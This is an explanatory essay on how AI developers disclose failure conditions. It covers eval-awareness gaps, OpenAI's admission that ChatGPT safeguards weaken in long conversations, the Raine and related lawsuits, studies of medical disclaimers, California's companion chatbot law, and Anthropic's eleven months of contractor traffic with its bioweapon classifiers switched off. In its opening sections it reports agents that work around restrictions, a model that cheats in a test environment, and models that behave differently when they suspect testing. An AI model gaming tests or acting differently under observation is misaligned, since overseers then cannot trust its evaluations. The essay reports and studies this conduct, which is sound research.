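Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about.

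Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents about the test. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the test's true purpose improved them substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. This makes sense if the agent is trying to do what it thinks the tester wants. For example, an agent that can't open a restricted file may look for a way around the restriction if it believes the test measures persistence, but stop if it believes the test measures respect for limits.

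An informal experiment on a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat on a task. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The two studies may not conflict, because the line also gave Fable 5.2 a strong hint about the test's purpose. peralice used a single environment for this comparison, did the work in a couple of days and called the results very tentative.

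Because the bias can go in either direction, a card should report its size as well as how often the model suspects a test. Anthropic found that awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the model's card for giving little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a customer knows that the audit results are less reliable but can't adjust for it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

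Comparisons between conditions should be more reliable than absolute rates. If a model is equally likely to identify short and long conversations as possible tests, the difference between their failure rates may be roughly right even if both rates are wrong. But a simulated user who complains for a hundred turns may seem less realistic than one who asks a single question. Developers should report how often the model identified a possible test in each condition, so readers can judge whether the comparison is fair.

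Records of real use avoid much of this problem and can also reveal rare failures. Before it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked at conversations from a trial with outside users who had agreed to share their data, and found no significant surprises. Hsu and Arnesen's team has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, and in *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes monitoring during deployment as one of its methods. However, a small trial can't uncover a failure that occurs once in a million queries, and most real use happens after the card is published. Developers would have to update their cards with what they learn in the following months, as drug companies update their labels.

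## OpenAI's warning about ChatGPT in long conversations

OpenAI gave its best-known warning about a failure condition in a blog post, not a system card. On 26 August 2025, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. The same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI has since reported large improvements, but users still can't tell from its figures how often the safeguards fail in long conversations.

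### A warning without a number

In the post, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked "more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in longer ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

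The post identifies the product, the circumstance and the safeguard, and its hotline example makes the problem easy to understand. But it doesn't give the size of the decline or the models affected. A worried parent who read it would have learned that long conversations were riskier, but not whether "long" meant 20 messages or 2,000. The post also doesn't advise users to do anything differently. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions, but OpenAI listed this among its existing protections without connecting it to the weakness.

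### What OpenAI knew before the post

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents' first filing, *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), already included failure to warn among its claims. In the later *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, they argue that OpenAI had known about the weakness in long conversations and hidden it. The evidence for this is stronger for some dates than for others:

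| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI drops its rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm, then launches GPT-4o, the model Adam used | OpenAI's published guidelines, as the Raines quote them |
| Before 11 April 2025 | OpenAI learns that safeguards weaken in long conversations | Allegation only |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes a much lower safety score for GPT-4o in conversations than on single prompts | The system card for GPT-5, as the Raines describe it |
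| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI writes that it has "learned over time" about the weakness | OpenAI's post |

The August system card is the best evidence. By the Raines' account, GPT-4o scored 100% in OpenAI's tests with single prompts about instructions for self-harm, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The tests may have differed in more than length, so the gap may not be due to length alone. Still, the card shows that OpenAI had a relevant number at least 19 days before the post and left it out.

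Neither document establishes what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive. The Raines allege that the company discovered the weakness either in rushed testing before it launched GPT-4o or in the months afterwards. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, OpenAI had strong evidence that one user was in danger, but it may not have connected such cases with the length of conversations. General Motors had a similar gap between what its records contained and what its investigators understood.

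The Raines may not need to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger. They rely on a California rule that a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" when it made the product. OpenAI ran a multi-turn test by August 2025, so a jury could reasonably ask why it couldn't have run one before launching GPT-4o.

It is also unclear how much the lawsuit prompted the post. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises made it important to do so sooner. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025), a spokesperson asked about the lawsuit described the weakness in almost the same words as the post and did not specifically address the allegations.

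The Raines accept that the weakness exists but call OpenAI's emphasis on it a distraction. They allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. They mainly blame the May 2024 change to OpenAI's guidelines, which instructed ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI also moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. If the Raines are right, an accurate warning about long conversations would not have covered the main danger to their son.

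### Improvements without baselines

A week after the post, OpenAI announced parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It also planned to send some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer. OpenAI published the first detailed results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80% across several areas of mental health.

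For some tests, OpenAI published the scores before and after the update. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that complied with its policies rose from 77% to 91%. Failures on this test therefore fell from 23% to 9%. The compliance score rose from 27% to 92% on conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

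Clinicians also found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so any measured failure rate depends partly on who grades the responses.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about long conversations. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of difficult ones. It did not define "long" in the text or explain whether the 95% referred to messages or to whole conversations. If it referred to conversations, one in 20 went wrong. If it referred to messages, and failures were independent, the chance of getting through 50 risky messages without a failure would be only

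0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

Failures probably cluster, so the real chance would be higher, but the two readings are still very different.

The next update came on 14 May 2026. In OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. It gave no starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean any of these:

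| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Unsafe responses remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60%, if the rate grew by half | 40% |
| 60% | 90%, if the rate grew by half | 10% |
| 40% | 90%, if it rose by 50 percentage points | 10% |

The relative gain is the same in the first and second rows, but four times as many unsafe responses remain in the first. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager use ChatGPT needs to know which row is correct.

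If the figure means that the rate of safe responses grew by half, the rate can't have started above 67%, since it would then have ended above 100%. If it means a rise of 50 percentage points, the rate started at 50% or less. Either way, at least a third of the responses in this test were not the intended safe ones before the update, although OpenAI had reported "over 95% reliability" in long conversations less than seven months earlier.

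Both reports can be true because the tests were different. The October test used conversations in which people asked for self-harm instructions, while the May test used conversations in which earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request. But someone who read only the October post could easily have concluded that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem.

The May update also dealt with danger that builds up across separate conversations. ChatGPT can now use "safety summaries", short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI reported that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others, but it again gave no baselines.

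### What outside researchers have measured

The most relevant outside test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), used chat logs supplied by 18 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, and had a range of models write new replies to the users' messages. Another model judged each reply.

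To measure the effect of conversation length, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation before it replied. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the shorter history and in 41.1% with 350 more messages. Failing to discourage self-harm is different from encouraging it. In the main test, which used the shorter histories, GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm, while the chatbots in the original conversations had facilitated it in 7% of replies.

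Each additional 100 messages of context made GPT-5.4 about 4 percentage points more likely to show delusional behaviour, such as claiming to be sentient, and about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. The extra context had no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harm. These results are more informative than a general statement that safety "may degrade", because they indicate which safeguards a developer should repair.

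The self-harm result depends on conversations from only six people, and the judge agreed with human raters about 78% of the time. The 41.1% comes only from conversations with at least 350 earlier messages, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers tested models directly, without ChatGPT's memory and other features. When they ran GPT-4o again, it behaved better than the chatbots in the original logs, so such tests may understate the problem in the actual product.

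Salmani and Lewis found a much steeper decline when they tested three downloadable models with a relentless simulated user. The decline began around the second reply, and about 70% of the total drop over 51 replies had happened by the sixth. If commercial chatbots follow a similar pattern, a warning about "very long" conversations would come too late for many users. But few people press a chatbot as hard as the simulated user did.

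*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 simulated patients to test models from DeepSeek, Google and xAI in conversations of up to 20 turns. It looked for failures such as promising that someone would definitely be fine, or taking on the role of a doctor. The first failure came after an average of 9.21 turns when the patient followed a fixed script, and 4.64 when the patient adapted to the model's replies. This shows that one-turn tests miss many failures, but it doesn't prove that safeguards weaken over a conversation, because a model with the same small chance of failure on every turn would also take several turns, on average, to fail for the first time.

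*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) offers some evidence about the cause. It modelled how false beliefs spread between people and chatbots, and found that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to sustain them, more than its tendency to mirror the user. Salmani and Lewis suspected a similar mechanism. Starting a new conversation might help by removing the earlier replies, unless the chatbot's memory brings them back.

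Conditions other than length also matter. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 54.8% of harmful responses came in the early stages of a simulated crisis, when people expressed their distress indirectly. That share isn't a failure rate, because it also depends on how many replies the researchers tested at each stage, but a notice still should not suggest that short conversations are safe. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also found large differences in how long models took to recognise signs of psychosis, so one number for all chatbots would be misleading.

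### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

The Raines argue that adequate warnings would have let them prevent or monitor Adam's use of ChatGPT, and would have made him more sceptical of it. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. TechSpot reported that the company blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

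The argument about the terms is a weak defence to a failure-to-warn claim. Users can't learn from a ban on discussing suicide that a safeguard becomes less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users, so such conversations were almost certainly foreseeable.

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, reported in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), is a better argument. But the total doesn't show whether the referrals became rarer over time or what else those replies contained. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI objected that the Raines had quoted the chats selectively, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's account.

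Other private suits make similar claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman who sued in April 2026 alleged failure to warn and asked the court to order safeguards against reinforcing delusions. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), both from June, also allege failure to warn. The Lines complaint adds "negligent undertaking", a claim that someone took on protecting others and did it carelessly.

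In October 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after what his father described as "a few conversations" over three months. If that is accurate, a notice that covered only long single conversations might not have seemed relevant to his family.

In another case, a woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known about the attacker's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court could accept that argument and still hold that OpenAI should tell its own users about a known weakness in its product.

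State governments have focused more on deception. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. Their examples include failing to discourage suicide, encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it had strong protections for young people and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

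A deception claim depends on the difference between what a company told people and what was true. The states may therefore find evidence about long conversations easier to use than the Raines do, because they can cite general assurances of safety without showing that a particular warning would have saved a particular person. But they would still have to show that the assurances were misleading, and OpenAI can respond that it has publicly acknowledged the weakness since August 2025.

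The cases were still pending in October 2026. A San Francisco court was handling many of the private suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, while the nine state suits were in separate state courts. Plaintiffs also kept filing new cases. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents alleged ChatGPT had designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive.

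### A sample notice

A drug label would put the main facts about this weakness in a few lines. The following version is for ChatGPT, with blanks where OpenAI would have to supply a figure:

| Part | Wording | Missing from public data |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | WARNING: PROTECTIONS FOR PEOPLE IN CRISIS MAY WEAKEN IN LONG CONVERSATIONS | |
| Condition | ChatGPT may respond well when you first mention suicide or self-harm but give an unsafe response later. This can also happen in short conversations. | The length at which the decline becomes substantial |
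| Size of effect | In difficult tests, ___% of conversations with 10 messages and ___% of those with 200 contained an unsafe response. | Both rates for the current model |
| Who is at risk | People thinking about suicide or self-harm, people losing touch with reality, and teenagers in distress. | How often failures lead to injury or death, and in which groups |
| What to do | Do not rely on ChatGPT in a crisis. Contact someone you trust or a crisis line, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK. If you are worried about someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours, ask them about it. | Whether a new conversation restores the protections, with memory on and off |
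| Version | Model ___, tested on ___. | Results for each version since August 2025 |

Until OpenAI adds the rates, it could cite the result from Moore and colleagues, with a note that they tested an older model outside ChatGPT. That would probably meet the "reasonable evidence" standard for US drug labels.

The notice doesn't advise people to start a new conversation. Doing that might remove the replies that are leading the model to respond badly, but it might also remove the messages that showed the person was at risk. OpenAI introduced its safety summaries partly because of this second problem. Without a test that measures both effects, directing people to human help is safer.

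This notice also poses an unusual risk of misuse, because the person most likely to exploit it is a suicidal user who wants an answer that ChatGPT has refused to give. The notice should therefore refer to "an unsafe response" and never suggest that persistence will produce instructions. OpenAI worded its hotline example with similar care. The remaining risk seems small compared with the benefit of alerting families, but OpenAI should test the wording with clinicians before using it.

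OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 in every million users, so a notice that helped even a small fraction of them could matter a great deal. However, people might not read such a notice inside a chatbot.

### Do lawsuits discourage candour?

The Raines' lawyers soon used OpenAI's post as evidence against the company. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* quotes the post under a heading that begins "OpenAI Now Admits" and alleges that "by its own admission" the company knew its safety systems degraded. This gives company lawyers a reason to advise against similar posts, because a competitor with the same weakness could have stayed silent and left plaintiffs without a statement to quote.

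But staying silent is also legally risky. If OpenAI had published a clear warning before Adam died, it would have been some of the company's best evidence against the failure-to-warn claim. A company that describes its weaknesses is also harder to accuse of deception, and lawyers can often obtain internal test results during a lawsuit anyway. So the threat of litigation gives a company good reasons to disclose a weakness early, but fewer once someone has been hurt.

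An early warning wouldn't protect a company against every claim. The Raines also argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI kept it on the market despite knowing about the flaw. A public warning makes that knowledge easier to prove.

OpenAI's later posts provide mixed evidence about whether the lawsuits made it more cautious. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, it published the embarrassing 27% score for the previous version of GPT-5. By May 2026 it faced more lawsuits and published improvements without baselines. Legal caution could explain the change, but so could a wish to make the results sound better, and two posts aren't enough to tell which.

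Under US drug rules, reporting a serious event isn't an admission of fault. Legislators could adopt a similar compromise for AI, so that a developer's notice about a safeguard couldn't be used as an admission of fault but the underlying tests and records could still be used as evidence. The protection should apply only if the developer published the notice within a fixed period after finding the problem, such as 30 days. Otherwise, a company could wait until it was sued to publish a notice and still get the same protection as one that had warned people in time.

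## Medical disclaimers and other warnings shown inside chatbots

Most chatbot users never open a system card or a developer's blog, but a warning about long conversations can reach them inside the product. However, models now give fewer medical disclaimers than they used to, and experiments suggest that general warnings do little to change people's behavior. Warnings about a specific risk look more promising, although the evidence for them is still limited.

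### The decline of medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 patient questions and 1,500 medical images. The questions came from common internet searches about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. The images were 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, each with a simple question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They gave each item to every model three times.

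Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of text answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. For images, the reported share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The starting figure for text comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines. Disclaimers were therefore already rare on some dangerous topics.

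The study's final figure for images is doubtful. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 26–69% of images in 2025, depending on the type of image. Weighting the four 2025 models equally gives an average of about 10%, and the study doesn't explain why its figure differs. OpenAI's rate still clearly fell, from about 24% of images for GPT-4 Turbo to none for GPT-4.5.

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count. They also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice an app displays around the conversation.

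The results are very different when advice to see a medical professional counts as a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. The models advised consulting a medical professional in 97% of their 908 answers, and the advice was stronger in more urgent cases. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on text questions in the first study, but 89% of its answers in the second contained a clear or urgent referral. The studies used different questions, but much of the gap must come from their definitions. For most patients, "see a doctor today" is probably more useful than "I am not a doctor" because it tells them what to do.

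Images may still be a weak point in newer models. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on questions about low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers to questions with images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in all 25 of its text answers and none of its five image answers. Five image questions per model is a very small sample, but if the pattern holds, attaching an image is a condition under which this safeguard often fails.

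Google has said that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tell people when to seek expert advice or check the information. But Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that no such disclaimer appears when users first see the medical advice. Developers have had little legal reason to show disclaimers consistently. Morton noted in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that there has been no consistent, enforceable requirement for them across jurisdictions.

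### Do people heed general warnings?

The best direct test used the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases. Each student then read an opposing diagnosis attributed to ChatGPT, and a randomly chosen half also saw the notice. The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

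The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice little weight to begin with, so there was little excess trust for the notice to correct. People who trust a chatbot more might react differently to the notice.

A warning can make a system seem more trustworthy. *Always Check Important Information!* describes three experiments on how people judge scientific text written by AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference, while a notice about AI's limitations raised the text's credibility. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that some people read disclaimers as a sign of honesty. But the survey had only 52 participants, and those who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one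 at the top of the page. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of the disclaimers' effect.

One small experiment had a more encouraging result. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 people ask simulated voice assistants about medicines and gave them potentially harmful advice in every case. When the advice came with a disclaimer that it was no alternative to a doctor's, people said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases, compared with 4 of 64 without the disclaimer. These were stated intentions after a first encounter, and several participants said they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time. Research on other products has also found that people pay less attention to warnings as they become familiar with a product.

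In Denecke and Gabarron's *But it sounded confident* (2026), 115 people judged 15 chatbot answers about common health problems. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for answers without one. The two groups contained different answers, so the survey can't isolate the effect of disclaimers, but the overlap in the ranges suggests that the symptom and the quality of the advice matter more.

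*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it describes, with 400 people, a permanent disclaimer and two other measures reduced excessive reliance on AI in some conditions but generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad. Source citations worked more reliably, perhaps because they make an answer easier to check.

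### Warnings triggered by the risk itself

A general notice looks the same whether the chatbot is suggesting a recipe or replying to someone in crisis. A triggered notice appears only under a risky condition, such as a very long session or a question about chest pain, and can name that condition. Because people see it less often, they should take longer to start ignoring it.

A disclaimer that the model adds at its own discretion isn't necessarily a good cue for users to be cautious. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no linear correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave disclaimers on a case and how often its answers were potentially harmful. A patient therefore couldn't have relied on a missing disclaimer as a sign that an answer was safe.

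Bickmore and colleagues also tested something closer to a triggered warning. Before giving advice, the assistant repeated the person's question, either correctly or in a garbled form. People accepted the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases after a correct repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. People had evidence of a particular failure when the assistant garbled their question, but a correct repetition gave them false confidence in bad advice.

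Telling people where an AI tends to fail can help too. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) tested such descriptions in three kinds of tasks, and overall accuracy improved in two. The benefit varied, partly because some descriptions didn't make clear what people should do instead. People also relied more on the AI in cases that the descriptions didn't cover. That helped in the experiment but could be dangerous with chatbots, because users who are warned only about long conversations may trust short ones too much.

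Some triggers are much more accurate than others. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in danger, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a million conversations it would trigger 50,850 warnings, of which only 900, or 1.8%, would reach someone in danger. A developer could instead trigger warnings after a set number of messages, which can be counted without error, but most long conversations are harmless. Requiring both a long conversation and an earlier sign of distress would reduce false alarms but would miss people whose distress the classifier didn't recognise.

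None of these experiments tested a warning that appears when a conversation becomes long. Developers could test one by varying its timing and wording.

### The notices in California's companion chatbot law

California requires some warnings by law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it may well include general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

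| Notice | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is artificial and not human | Any user | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled |
| The user is interacting with AI | Users the operator knows are minors | In every case |
| Take a break, and remember that the chatbot is not human | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing interaction, by default |
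| Companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors | All users | On the app, website or other means of access |
| A referral to a crisis service | Any user | When the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |

California's companion chatbot law doesn't explain how to apply its "reasonable person" test. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to give the notice even when they think most people already know the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

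The crisis referral is the best of these notices because it responds to what the user has written and tells them where to get help. However, it depends on the chatbot recognising the danger, which it may fail to do late in a conversation. The statement about minors is much weaker because it doesn't explain which minors are at risk or why, so a parent can't tell whether it applies to their child.

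The break reminder appears after three hours, which is late. A teenager who sends one message a minute would have sent 180 by then, while in Salmani and Lewis's tests most of the decline came within six replies. The required text also doesn't include a warning that safeguards can weaken. A break may help the teenager without restoring the safeguards, because the earlier messages are still there if the teenager returns to the same conversation.

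The reminder also goes only to users the operator knows are minors, so a teenager who gives a false age may never see it. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required a notice that the chatbot is artificial before every interaction and every three hours, for users of any age.

### Can reminders harm isolated users?

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that requiring chatbots to remind users that they're talking to a machine may be ineffective or even harmful (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know that their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Many confide in it precisely because it won't judge them or gossip, so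 a reminder could encourage them to confide more and deepen their attachment. These confidences don't have the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026).

Reminders that a chatbot isn't a person could also cause distress. Like the antidepressant warning, they are true but might leave some vulnerable people worse off. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel lonelier after such a reminder, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

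Their paper is an opinion piece that draws on research about attachment and loneliness rather than a trial of the reminders. They accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts and, as Michigan State University (2026) reports, want research on how to phrase them. The paper is a good argument against assuming that reminders work, but it doesn't establish that they do harm on balance.

The argument also mainly concerns the words "not human", and the case for suggesting a break is stronger. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that users of AI companions described constant follow-up questions that drew them into further conversation. When one man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, it asked him to tell it more and offered to keep going for as long as he liked. A scheduled break gives people a stopping point that such a product may not otherwise provide.

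Some users may also need the reminder that the chatbot isn't human. Models sometimes claim to be sentient, as in Moore and colleagues' tests, and a user who has started to believe such a claim may need the reminder more than one who knowingly chose an artificial companion.

A sensible compromise would be to suggest a break and contact with a friend or relative, and to mention gently that the chatbot isn't human. During a crisis, the referral should come first. California's law gives operators some freedom over wording and lets them send reminders early. But they must tell a known minor that the chatbot isn't human at least once every three hours of continuing use, even if they think the moment is wrong.

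### Who can act on a warning

A user can act on a warning only if they can recognise the condition and do something about it. Many failure conditions don't meet that test:

| Failure condition | What the user can do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards weaken in a long conversation | Turn to a person or crisis line for help | The developer or deployer can limit the length or add checks |
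| A medical answer about an image comes without a disclaimer | Ask a doctor about the image | The developer can add the disclaimer |
| An agent's monitor may step in too late | Watch the agent and limit its access | The deployer can require approval for risky actions |
| A monitor doesn't run in one interface | Very little, since the interface is usually invisible | The deployer can choose another interface |
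| Fine-tuning has weakened the safety training | Very little, for the same reason | The deployer can repeat the safety tests before release |
| Account enforcement misses a banned person who returns | Nothing | The developer can improve detection, and a regulator with the power to do so can demand evidence that it works |

Warning users about the last three conditions would mostly shift responsibility to people who can't do anything about them. Even for the first condition, a warning can't replace a better safeguard.

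Regulators can also check whether the notices work. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The law doesn't require them to report how many people expressed suicidal thoughts and received no referral, or what users did after seeing one. Without that information, a rise in referrals could mean that the chatbot had become better at recognising distress, more users were in distress, or more people were using it.

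## Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic

Disclosure can't cover a failure condition that the developer hasn't noticed, and it gives users nothing to act on if the condition doesn't affect their own conversations. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its second risk report, about four months after it found and closed the gap.

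### A setting that turned off blocking and logging

Anthropic began releasing models with these classifiers in May 2025. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractor traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use, which stopped the classifiers from blocking anything. Roughly 50,000 people with this access generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

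The flag also turned off logging, so harmful requests never reached anyone who could review them. An empty log looks the same whether nobody has asked for anything dangerous or the log isn't working. Anthropic could have told the two apart by regularly sending, through every channel, a harmless message designed to trigger the classifier and checking that the block appeared in the log.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many couldn't screen out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about (individuals or small groups with limited resources). Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Customers faced a much stricter check. Anthropic has described examining an organisation's legitimacy and security practices before letting it use models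 without these classifiers.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model itself or any customer data.

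### What the later review could find

Because the classifiers had left no record, Anthropic had to review the raw transcripts. It prompted another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content in every message a person had sent during the eleven months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random selection of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered information with both harmless and harmful uses.

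This is good evidence that nobody ran a long weapons project through the platforms. Suppose that such a project took 40 conversations and Sonnet 5 caught only one in five harmful conversations. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 40 would be

0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.01%

But the same model would miss a single harmful conversation 80% of the time. The misses may not be independent, since a careful person could disguise every request the same way.

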